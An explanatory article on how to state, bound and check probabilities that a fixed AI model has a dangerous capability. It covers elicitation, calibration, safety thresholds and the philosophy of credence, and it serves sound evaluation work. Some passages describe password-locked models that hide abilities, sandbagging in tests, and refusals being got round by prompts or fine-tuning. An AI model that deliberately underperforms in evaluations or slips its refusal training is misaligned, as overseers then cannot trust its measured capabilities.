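# Stating and checking the probability that a finished AI model has a capability

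## What does it mean to give odds on an ability a model already has or lacks?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model: they run it on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Once training stops and the weights no longer change, the model is fixed. The conditions in which it is used can still vary, including the wording of the request (the prompt), the software tools it can use and how long it can run before answering.

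A model's abilities emerge together from training rather than being programmed one at a time, and its developers find out what they are by testing it afterwards. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators therefore test new models on many tasks. On some subjects, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer systems, they also have to judge what the model could do if someone more persistent than they are used it. They may write that it "very likely lacks" the ability, that they "cannot rule it out", or that there is a 30% chance that better methods would reveal it.

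### Why testers can miss an ability

Elicitation means trying to get a model to show its full ability. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, lists the common techniques in its guide *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can write prompts that push the model to plan or to break a task into parts. They can give it access to a command line or the internet, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They can also build a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a task in repeated steps. Light further training counts as elicitation too. According to the Institute, research has found that such techniques can produce gains comparable to those from training with five to twenty times as much computing power.

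A latent capability is an ability that a fixed model has but that ordinary use or testing has not yet shown. Tests often miss such an ability because they allow the model too few tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare the usual practice to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. They gave up to twelve models far larger token budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, published tests typically allow about 64,000 tokens per attempt; the researchers allowed five million. Scores rose substantially on that exam and in research-level mathematics, command-line work and cybersecurity, while other benchmarks gained less. Some of the improvement came from letting the model submit answers repeatedly, and in one version of the experiment it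 was told each time whether it was right. Users in the field will often have no such help. However, the researchers deliberately used simple techniques, and a determined team could have drawn more ability out of the models.

In other cases, the model needs a small change to its weights before it shows the ability. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on examples of a task, and *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* examines how little fine-tuning is needed. In its experiments, adjusting between 10 and 100 randomly chosen parameters (single numbers among the weights) closed up to half the gap between an untuned model and a fully tuned one. Adjusting thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Large models have billions of parameters, and a hundred of them can store little of a new skill, which suggests that much of the skill was there before the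 tuning began.

That reading requires a way to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one, since enough training can teach a model almost anything. *Bits That Count* proposes measuring how much generalisable information a model takes in during the extra training. If the ability was already present, a few bits from a single example can unlock a large part of the model's best performance, whereas teaching a new ability produces a different pattern. The distinction is still somewhat blurred, which matters when reading a claim about a fixed model, because the claim concerns the model before any tuning.

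In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested elicitation techniques on them. Because the researchers knew the ability was there, they could see which techniques revealed it. The paper also cites many cases outside the laboratory in which people drew latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

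Sometimes the testers also did not try everything. Anthropic (2026), in the running history of its safety policy, records an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques. The missing techniques included best-of-N (taking the best of several answers) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers).

### Success rates, credences and forecasts

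Suppose a tester gives a model fifty computer intrusion tasks and it completes twenty. "The model solved 40% of the tasks" reports a success rate, the share of attempts the model completed under stated conditions. That rate may well change with a bigger computing budget or a better scaffold, even though the model is the same, which is why McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish performance as a curve over computing budgets instead of a single score.

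"There is a 40% chance that the model can do this" expresses a credence, which is the speaker's degree of belief, given the evidence, stated as a probability. It does not mean that the model succeeds on four attempts in ten. For an agreed amount of effort and standard of success, the model either has the ability or lacks it. Similarly, the suit of a playing card face down on a table is settled, yet someone who has not looked can sensibly put the chance of a heart at one in four, and someone who has glimpsed a red corner can put it at one in two.

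A model's success rate on a task can differ widely from the credence that it can do the task at all. If a model attempts a difficult task a hundred times and succeeds twice, its success rate is 2%, but the credence that it can do the task should be close to 100%, unless the grading was faulty. If it fails all hundred times in a clumsy set-up, its success rate is zero, but a careful tester might still hold a credence of 20% or 30% that it would succeed in a better one. When Anthropic admitted to its missing techniques, it also expressed a credence, though without a number, by saying it believed the risk that it had substantially under-elicited its models was low.

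"A model will do this by next year" is a forecast that includes models nobody has built yet, so it depends on how much money developers spend, which chips they can buy and what their researchers discover. If every developer stopped training tomorrow, the forecast would lose most of its support, but a credence about an existing model would not change. Tense doesn't reliably separate the two, because people often state a credence about an existing model in the future tense. For example, "there is a 30% chance that someone will get this model to do it" is about weights that already exist.

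*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the use of evaluations in regulation, likewise distinguishes the assumptions behind evaluating existing models from those behind forecasting future ones. It argues that developers should have to state and defend both sets, and that many of the assumptions cannot yet be defended well. In practice, evaluation and forecasting are easy to confuse because one experiment can inform both. The AI Security Institute sees promise in elicitation as a cheap guide to future capabilities, presumably because an ability that takes great effort to elicit from one model may be easy to elicit from its successor. The same experiment can therefore support one probability that the current model has an ability and another that a future model will have it, and different events will settle each.

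### Calibration

A credence of 30% is compatible with either outcome, so neither can prove it wrong. But an outsider can check a long run of such statements for calibration, which is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. If a tester is calibrated, about 30% of the claims they give a probability of 30% turn out to be true.

In this invented example, two testers each make forty claims of the form "a skilled team could get this model to do X within a month" and give each claim a probability. Both use the same spread of probabilities. Teams then spend a month on each claim to settle it. The results follow.

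| Probability stated | Number of claims | Proved true, Tester A | Proved true, Tester B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Tester A is very well calibrated. Tester B underrates models, especially where it matters most. The models had 35% of the abilities that B called 10% likely. Luck is unlikely to explain that row. If each of the twenty claims had an independent 10% chance of being true, seven or more would be true in only about one in 400 such sets. The middle row is weaker evidence, because a perfectly calibrated tester who gives 30% to ten claims will find six or more of them true about one time in twenty.

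A single result can prove a claim wrong only if the claim was exactly 0% or 100%. Suppose tester B says 10% and the model turns out to have the ability. B may still be well calibrated, because one in ten of a calibrated tester's 10% claims comes true. If the model turns out to lack the ability, that result is consistent with B's 10%, but also with 1% or 40%. Real claims are also less independent than the invented ones. One new elicitation method can make a dozen claims about the same model come true at once, so a record of forty claims may carry little more information than a record of five or six independent ones.

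A tester can be well calibrated without being useful. Thirteen of Tester A's forty claims proved true. A colleague who knew only that proportion and gave every claim 33% would also be calibrated, but would be no help in deciding which of the forty abilities to guard against. Forecasters therefore also use proper scoring rules, which reward them for stating their actual credence and penalise them for failing to separate likely claims from unlikely ones.

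### What hangs on the judgement

Many large developers have published safety policies built around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers the policies of at least twelve developers and finds that seven of the policies deal with elicitation.

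OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. In biology, a model is at High if it could give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model is at Critical if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also pairs thresholds with safeguards. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone.

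Such a scheme relies heavily on the finding that a model is below every threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of the listed levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, because it should not have the abilities needed to cause severe harm. If that finding is wrong, the model is released with protections meant for a weaker one, and a developer that has published the weights cannot recall them. Google warns that other people may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than the company puts into assessing risk, and concludes that evaluations need to be conservative.

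Wrongly concluding that a model has a dangerous ability would bring the same delays and restrictions as a correct finding, but without averting any danger. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows what these can involve. When the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring requires computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. By the time of OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that the model did meet the threshold, and it warned users that the new checks would sometimes delay legitimate work, including defensive security.

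The size of the credence matters as well as its direction. Suppose that safeguards impose a loss of one unit whether or not the model has the ability, that they work completely, and that going without them leads to a loss of fifty units if it does. The expected loss without safeguards is then fifty times the credence, so they are worth having whenever the credence exceeds 2%. No one can fill in the real figures with much confidence. But "very likely lacks" could mean 1% to the writer and 10% to the reader, and in this example safeguards are worth having at 10% but not at 1%.

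All such judgements have the problem of one-sided resolution, meaning that a demonstration can prove a model has an ability but no test can prove it lacks one, because the next team may try something new. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. The invented testers avoided this problem only because their claims specified a skilled team and a one-month limit.

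## What must a claim specify before a probability can attach to it?

A probability attaches to a statement that is either true or false, and "the model can break into a company's network" is too vague to be either. One reader might take it to mean that the model gets in on most attempts after a simple typed request, and another that a skilled team could get it to succeed once after a month's work. Both may have read the same test results, yet one may say 3% and the other 60% without disagreeing about any fact. The claim is unclear partly because "can" is ambiguous and partly because speakers leave out the circumstances.

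### What "can" means

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply philosophical work on human abilities to AI models. They start from a view they think most practitioners hold, that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least some conditions. The conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing each word of the output and any software around the weights. On this view, one failed set-up does not show that the model lacks the ability, which seems right.

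However, the view also counts accidental successes. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without doing the addition. If every prompt included the right answer in this way, the model would get a perfect score. Memorisation causes the same problem in real tests. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of cause-and-effect problems.

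They therefore propose a conditional analysis, on which a model has an ability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds, across a range of suitable questions, whenever it is "trying". A model counts as trying to do a task when doing that task is the best explanation of its output, which implies no inner will. A tester can often check this by altering the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. If it is following the instruction to say 57, it will keep saying 57 when the numbers change.

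Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a tester who asks for malware may get only refusals. On this analysis, those refusals reveal nothing about whether the model can write malware, because it was not trying to. The tester should set them aside and judge only the real attempts. This fits the evidence that cleverly worded prompts get round refusals and a little further training undoes them, which would be hard to explain if refusal training had destroyed the ability.

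The analysis has trouble with a perfect version of the same training, after which no prompt could get the model to try to write malware. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem and point to a repair from the literature on human abilities: some action that leads to success must be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of producing it. But even with a better definition of ability, a tester still has to decide which methods are allowed. Nobody can get malware out of this model by prompting alone, though somebody probably can with an hour of further training.

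### Defining an ability by its score

The main rival approach defines an ability by measured performance, without using the idea of "trying". Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who study how to transfer abilities between models, say a model has an ability when its average score over a stated range of questions and prompts is well above a baseline and remains so when the wording changes slightly.

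Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to each problem separately in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* They call a problem feasible for a model if a single attempt has at least a 12.5% chance of success, the rate at which eight attempts yield one success on average. They treat the ability as absent below about 2.3%. The 2.3% figure comes from a statistical rule of thumb that if 128 attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is under about 3 in 128.

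Anyone can compute whether a model meets a definition like this, which is a great advantage, but a model that refuses every question gets the same zero as one that cannot answer. The cut-offs are also a matter of choice. Wang and colleagues describe a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so the model counts as incapable. Yet someone who could make a thousand attempts and recognise a correct one would have about a 91% chance of at least one success.

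Harding and Sharadin object to letting a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, define an ability. Most abilities have no benchmark, and they doubt that some, such as making new scientific discoveries, will ever have a good one. This is a fair objection to a general theory of ability, but measured performance is still the better starting point for stating probabilities because it provides an event that people can observe. The conditional analysis then helps the tester decide which observations to discard.

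### The parts of a claim

A claim should first specify whether it is about a model, a product built on the model, or a person using it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a product with a filter that catches every harmful output before a user sees it. The product lacks the harmful ability, but the model inside still has it, and someone who stole the weights would get the model without the filter. They also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with its help. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns meaningful help to people with basic training, so a test of the model working alone can only partly settle whether the model meets it.

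The claim must also specify the task and the pass mark. "Cyber ability" might mean answering exam questions about security, finding a flaw in a small program or moving unnoticed through a defended network. Success at one of these tasks is evidence about the others only to the extent that they are similar. The pass mark should exclude successes that come from luck or from copying a known solution, for example by using problems that were never in the training data.

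A claim must specify both the required success rate and the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2%, that gives 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. Extra attempts help more on some tasks than on others. An intruder knows at once when an attempt has worked, although the failures may alert the defenders. A novice who asks for a laboratory procedure a hundred times may be unable to tell the one good answer from the rest. So the claim should also specify who or what picks out the successful attempt.

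The claim should also list the tools the model can use. A command line lets a model test its own code, which may be all the help it needs. A program that already contains a working attack does part of the task for the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating the model and its surrounding software together as a new model when that software becomes complex enough.

The largest item a claim must specify is usually the elicitation budget, which is the methods, money, time and data it allows for drawing out the capability. This budget is of little use unless the claim also gives some idea of who will use it and when.

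### Whose effort the test stands for

Developers cannot include the terrorists or criminals they worry about in a test, so somebody has to stand in for them. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, bases its account of testing on this substitution. It treats a capability as a number, an upper limit on how high a given model could score on some measure of harm in a given deployment, such as how many backdoors, or hidden ways in, it plants in a company's code each month. Testers build a task that resembles the real one, elicit the best performance they can from the model and extrapolate to the measure of harm. The result is a true upper limit only if their elicitation is at least as effective as any that could occur in the deployment.

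When the danger comes from people, judging whether a red team (testers who play the attacker) can stand in for them mostly means comparing labour and skill. In Redwood Research's example, a red team of a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists it represents and is probably more skilled, but it can't match the labour and skill of the whole open-source community. The probability can therefore be much lower for a claim that names "a lone attacker" than for one that names "anyone", even if the model and the task are the same.

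A model could also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately performs worse in the test than in use. One common defence is to test a version that the developer has trained to help with every request. Redwood Research argues that this training should remove a general reluctance to do harm, because the reluctance would also appear during training. A model that held back only on a few sensitive tests might still do so after the training.

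Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself is a stronger defence, but it can fail. Good human demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them. They may also teach the model to work like a person when its own methods would work better. Redwood Research notes that AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training by reward doesn't require imitating people, but it can reinforce only the strategies that the model tries.

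Testers can practice recovering hidden abilities on models known to have them, such as the password-protected ones that Hofstätter and colleagues used. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced such models, which imitate a much weaker model unless given the password. Redwood Research considers this kind of practice useful but limited. An ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one that became hidden naturally, and nobody can practice recovering an ability that no one has yet seen in a model.

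Any such upper limit also goes out of date. Redwood Research restricts its argument to deployments where the model and its surroundings stay fixed, because no red team can match everything the research community may later invent. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and react if the results get worse.

A claim needs a date, and the wording of the date matters. "With methods public on 1 January 2027" limits the claim to what known techniques can get from existing weights. "By 1 January 2029" also includes techniques invented in the following two years, so its probability is partly a forecast of research.

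### Where eliciting becomes training

Almost every claim that a model has an ability would be true if unlimited further training were allowed, but there is no obvious place to set the limit. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. A team trying extremely hard to bring out a dangerous ability may take the same steps as a team trying to teach it to the model.

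*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the code-writing model Codex, proposed an early definition of capability. Under it, a model is capable of a task if prompting can get it to do the task, or if fine-tuning can do so with much less data than the original training used. The data limit is easy to check but generous. If the original training used ten trillion tokens, a thousandth of that is still ten billion, enough to teach the model a good deal. The paper also allows any other technique that harnesses latent abilities "rather than adding new capabilities", which assumes the distinction between latent and new abilities that the definition was meant to supply.

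A limit on computation has similar strengths and weaknesses. Harding and Sharadin treat success after very little extra computation, relative to the original training, as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit. Balasubramanian and colleagues use a stricter test, which counts an ability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training. An ability that appears after tuning fifty parameters would be absent by their definition but present by the Codex paper's. Their own steering method uses a pattern taken from another model that already has the ability, so ruling out training does not rule out all outside help.

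The number of tuned parameters does not give a sharp boundary either. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments in which the recovered share of the performance gap rises along a smooth S-shaped curve as more parameters are tuned, so any cut-off has to be set by convention.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give an exact definition of the kind of information measure that *Bits That Count* proposes. Just before the model trains on each example, they calculate how many bits it would take to encode the right answer using the model's current predictions. An answer that the model already rates as likely takes few bits. They then subtract the finished model's average for new examples from each count and add up the differences. Suppose that four examples take 6, 3, 2 and 1 bits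 and the finished model averages 1 bit per new example. The differences are 5, 2, 1 and 0, so the model has learned 8 bits of generally useful information.

As the training set grows, the average per example falls steadily when tuning elicits an ability, but it may rise for a while when tuning teaches one, because training must cover many separate pieces before the model can generalise. Donoway and colleagues also report that when only a limited set of parameters can change, performance starts to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and at more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching.

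Donoway and colleagues' best evidence is an experiment in which they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication. A later task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of ten to a hundred. The measure therefore seems to depend on what the model already knows. However, its value also depends on the training method, and a tester has to tune the model to obtain it. Before tuning, they point out, a model with a latent ability can score the same as a model without it.

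In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) ask which behaviours a model can practically reach, because a language model gives nearly every string of words some tiny probability and so almost any behaviour is possible. They call training elicitation when it makes reachable behaviours more common, and creation when it brings new ones within reach through search, tools or new information.

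A big improvement can come from elicitation alone. One common kind of reward training penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Ideally, this training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. An answer that was originally a thousand times less likely than another becomes the more likely of the two once its reward is higher by more than β ln 1,000, or about 6.9β. A behaviour that almost no test would have caught can therefore become normal after training. Li and Liu would look for such a behaviour by drawing many more samples from the original model.

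Wang and colleagues use the words differently. They trained models on single steps of invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems of two to five steps. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps. In their illustration, raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 70% raises success on a five-step problem from 0.24% to about 17%. They call this a new capability because the original model would normally fail all 128 attempts. But the original model would almost certainly produce a correct answer within a few thousand attempts, so the ability would be old by Li and Liu's test. The same results can therefore get either label, depending on how many attempts count as practical.

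A claim can limit further training to, say, 0.1% of the computing power used for the original training. Its probability then concerns success within that limit, whether one calls the process eliciting or teaching. Such a limit also helps address the practical worry of how much an attacker would have to spend. The claim should also say what the training data may contain, because success after practice on the test itself is poor evidence of what the model could do before. For example, Redwood Research remarks that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appeared in a prompt, if someone trained it to do exactly that.

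### Why a larger budget cannot lower the probability

Once claims state their budgets, their probabilities have to fit together. Suppose that budget B allows everything that budget A allows and perhaps more, while the model, task, pass mark and date stay the same. Every way of succeeding within A is then also a way of succeeding within B, so:

P(success within B) = P(success within A) + P(success within B but not within A)

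The last term cannot be negative, so the probability for B is at least as high as the probability for A. The formula for repeated attempts is a special case, because an extra attempt never reduces the chance of at least one success. A tester who assigns 20% to success with a week of prompting and 15% to success with a month of prompting plus fine-tuning has made a mistake that anyone can spot without running a test.

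The rule does not rank a large budget for prompting against a small one that includes fine-tuning, since neither includes everything the other allows. It can also fail when a claim is about what a particular team will achieve, because a bigger team might waste its money on a bad plan. Specifying in the claim that the larger effort begins by repeating the smaller one removes this second problem.

Suppose the statement that a model "lacks dangerous cyber ability" refers to one task, which is to start from an ordinary employee's account and copy a marked file from a protected server, with no human help during the attempt. Testers try the model on ten simulated company networks that are new to it, and it passes if it succeeds at least once on five or more of them. The model has a command line and standard security software, and the testers may use any method public on 1 December 2026. The table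 turns the statement into three claims, and each claim's budget includes the previous one's. The probabilities are invented.

| | One-week claim | Three-month claim | One-year claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the eliciting | One security tester | Five security specialists | Twenty specialists, some in machine learning |
| Money | $5,000 | $200,000 | $5 million |
| Attempts per network | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
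| Methods | Prompting | Prompting and custom scaffolds | The same, plus fine-tuning with up to 0.1% of the original computing power, never on the test networks |
| Probability of success | 4% | 15% | 40% |
| Probability of failure | 96% | 85% | 60% |

Saying that the model "very likely lacks" the capability is fair for the one-week claim, which has a 4% probability, but misleading for the one-year claim, which has a 40% probability. A failed one-week test would lower the probability of the one-year claim only to 37.5%. That figure is the 36 percentage points that depend on the larger budget, divided by the 96% chance that the one-week test fails.

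The claim a developer should care about depends on who can access the model. If outsiders can use it only through a monitored website that offers no fine-tuning, the three-month claim may closely describe the real threat. If the developer plans to publish the weights, even the one-year claim may be too narrow, because it leaves out every method invented after 1 December 2026.

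## What is there to be uncertain about once the weights are fixed?

The one-year claim has a probability of 40%, although the model will not change during the year. The weights already determine how it would respond to anything the twenty specialists might try. The probability partly reflects the testers' ignorance of those responses and partly reflects chance, because a model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A tester who confuses chance with ignorance can be badly wrong about what a persistent attacker would achieve.

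### Chance and ignorance

In April 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where intelligence analysts suspected Osama bin Laden was living. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) uses this decision to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Bin Laden either was or was not in the compound, and Obama did not know which. The raid's success also depended on machinery and on how both sides fought that night, so the same mission might work one night and fail the next. Psychologists call ignorance of a fact epistemic uncertainty and chance variation aleatory uncertainty.

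Even with fixed weights, a tester can be uncertain both because the model's output involves chance and because they don't yet know how the model will answer. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A tester can remove nearly all of this chance by setting the software to pick the most likely token every time, but until they run the model, they still won't know whether its answer is right.

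Suppose that a tester considers three possible success rates for a model on an intrusion task. The tester gives a credence of 60% to a rate so close to zero that no affordable number of attempts would help, 30% to a rate of 2%, and 10% to a rate of 50%. The probability that the next attempt succeeds is the average of the three rates, weighted by the credences:

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.056, or 5.6%

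*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) explains this kind of calculation with two urns. In one urn 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other 80% are. Someone who picks an urn without knowing which is which, and then draws a marble, has a 60% chance of drawing red.

The table extends the tester's calculation to more attempts, assuming the attempts are independent given the success rate. For comparison, the last column shows the result if the tester knew the rate was 5.6%.

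| Attempts | At least one success if the rate is 2% | At least one success if the rate is 50% | Tester's credence in at least one success | Same, if the rate were known to be 5.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 18% | 99.9% | 15% | 44% |
| 100 | 87% | almost 100% | 36% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 40% | almost 100% |

For a single attempt the last two columns agree, but for a hundred attempts they are 36% and 99.7%. More attempts help only if the model can do the task, and the tester thinks it 60% likely that it can't. A report that gave only the 5.6% would omit the figure that matters most to anyone worried about an attacker who keeps trying.

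### Degrees of belief

The tester's 60%, 30% and 10% are degrees of belief, not measurements of the model. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently argued that a probability is a person's degree of belief, which shows in the bets the person would accept. De Finetti later wrote that "probability does not exist", by which he meant outside people's minds.

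*Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) describes how the betting method turns a belief into a number. For the one-year claim, the tester chooses between two ways to win a prize. One bet wins if the specialists succeed, and the other wins if a marble drawn from an urn of 100, 30 of them red, is red. A tester who prefers to bet on the specialists has a credence of at least 30% that they will succeed. The tester's credence is the percentage of red marbles at which they have no preference between the two bets. The method works equally well for a future event and a settled fact, provided that the tester doesn't know the answer and somebody will eventually find it out.

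Degrees of belief still have to follow the rules of probability. Suppose a tester would pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the specialists succeed, and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if they fail. Someone who sells the tester both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. De Finetti showed that anyone whose prices break the rules of probability can be made to take a guaranteed loss in this way.

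He also explained what it means to have credences about an unknown success rate. Suppose a tester regards a long series of attempts as exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any sequence of results depends on the number of successes and not their order. De Finetti proved that the tester's credences must then take the form used in the table, an average over possible rates. For the three rates above, the probability of success on both of the next two attempts is 0.3 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%. If the tester knew that the rate was 5.6%, it would be 0.3%. The probabilities differ because a success on the first attempt would be strong evidence for the 50% rate. For a fixed model in a fixed set-up, the unknown rate is a real quantity determined by the weights and the sampling rule, although de Finetti regarded such rates as a convenient fiction.

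Bets are an imperfect measure of belief. Heath and Tversky had 55 students answer general knowledge questions, state how confident they were in each answer, and then choose between betting on the answer and entering a lottery with the same odds. If only belief mattered, the students would have been indifferent between the two. They tended to choose the lottery when their confidence was below about 65% and their own answer when it was higher. Heath and Tversky conclude that people like to bet on subjects they feel they know. A security specialist might therefore bet more readily on a claim about hacking than on an equally probable claim about biology.

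A deeper worry is that the rules let one tester say 3% and another 60% about the same claim without either being inconsistent. Ramsey's and de Finetti's account gives no reason to prefer either number until evidence comes in, though the testers' past calibration may provide one.

### Which frequency?

Frequentist statisticians define a probability as the share of cases with a given outcome in a long series of similar cases. They can give a probability to the model's next sampled answer, because anyone could sample thousands more. They object to giving one to "the model has this ability", since there is only one such model and it either has the ability or lacks it. They can still estimate limits on the model's success rate. For example, the rule that Wang and colleagues use sets an upper limit with 95% confidence after a run of failures. The 95% is how often the rule gives a correct limit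 over many uses, not the probability that this particular limit is correct.

The objection is right that 40% is not a property of the model, but a developer must still decide what to do about this one model, and that decision implies a credence even if nobody writes it down. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth having if the probability was above 2%, so a developer that leaves them out is acting as if it were lower. Frequencies also matter when someone checks the tester's calibration, because the check compares the probabilities the tester gave with how often the capabilities turned out to be present.

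Counting past cases raises another difficulty, the reference class problem. In an invented example, independent teams have checked sixty rule-out claims, which are statements that a model is below a capability threshold, and found twelve of them (20%) wrong. Ten of the sixty concerned models from one developer, and five of those were wrong. In another fifteen, the original testers had used fine-tuning, and only one of those (about 7%) was wrong. A new claim concerns a model from the same developer, tested with fine-tuning. One could put the probability that this claim is wrong at 20%, 50% or 7%, depending on whether one counts all sixty claims, those about the developer's models, or those based on fine-tuning.

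The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide reasoning and decisions, not only frequentism. Believers in subjective probability can escape it by allowing any consistent set of credences, but then their theory no longer gives anyone a reason to rely on those credences.

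Hájek responds by treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, the claim has a probability of being wrong only given some stated information. The 20%, 50% and 7% no longer conflict, because each is conditional on different information. He concedes that the practical problem remains, since a developer still has to choose which information to use. Using everything known about the model may leave only two past cases in the class, or none. Testers then have to weigh a broad class with plenty of cases against a narrow one that resembles the present case more closely. Someone who makes hundreds of such estimates can learn which classes have led to good predictions on the whole, though this does not show which number is right for one particular model.

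### When the answer is a matter of arithmetic

A model's developer may have all the information that determines whether the model passes a particular test and still not know the result, because it hasn't done the computation. The weights, the test questions, the grading program and the random seed (the number from which the sampling software generates its seemingly random choices) determine the result by arithmetic, just as the definition of pi determines its billionth digit. Philosophers use the term logical uncertainty for this kind of uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows, which differs from that of someone looking at the back of a playing card, who lacks a piece of information.

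Running the test removes the uncertainty about its result, but a claim about an ability usually covers far more than that test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens, and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Some of the remaining uncertainty is ordinary uncertainty about things outside the model, such as which ideas the twenty specialists will have, or whether a procedure that the model writes would work in a real laboratory.

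Standard probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty. Under its rules, every logical truth has probability 1, and a conclusion is at least as probable as the facts from which it follows. Anyone who is certain of the weights, the seed and the code must therefore be certain of the test result before running anything. De Finetti's betting argument leads to the same requirement. Suppose a tester pays 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the model passes, and the model fails. The tester was bound to lose, and someone who could calculate faster could have known that beforehand.

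The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to develop the theory, remarked in 1967 that it would require a person betting on a remote digit of pi to calculate that digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking responded in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) with a looser idea of what is possible, in which a statement remains possible for a person until that person knows it to be false, even if its falsehood follows from other things the person knows. The statistician I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thought alone and called them "dynamic". He gave the example of chess, where the rules settle whether a position is a forced win, yet a player can sensibly give odds and revise them after analysing a few more moves.

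Hacking and Good made such credences respectable but gave no general method for setting them. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one based on an imaginary market, in which a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day an algorithm sets the prices, while a separate program slowly proves more theorems. The algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss.

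Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists. Its price for every provable statement approaches $1, and its price for every refutable statement approaches $0. The algorithm also learns patterns before proofs are found. For instance, if no fast method can predict certain remote digits of pi, it eventually sets a price of about 10 cents on the statement that such a digit is a 7. This is a strong argument that assigning a probability of 10% to an arithmetic statement can be coherent.

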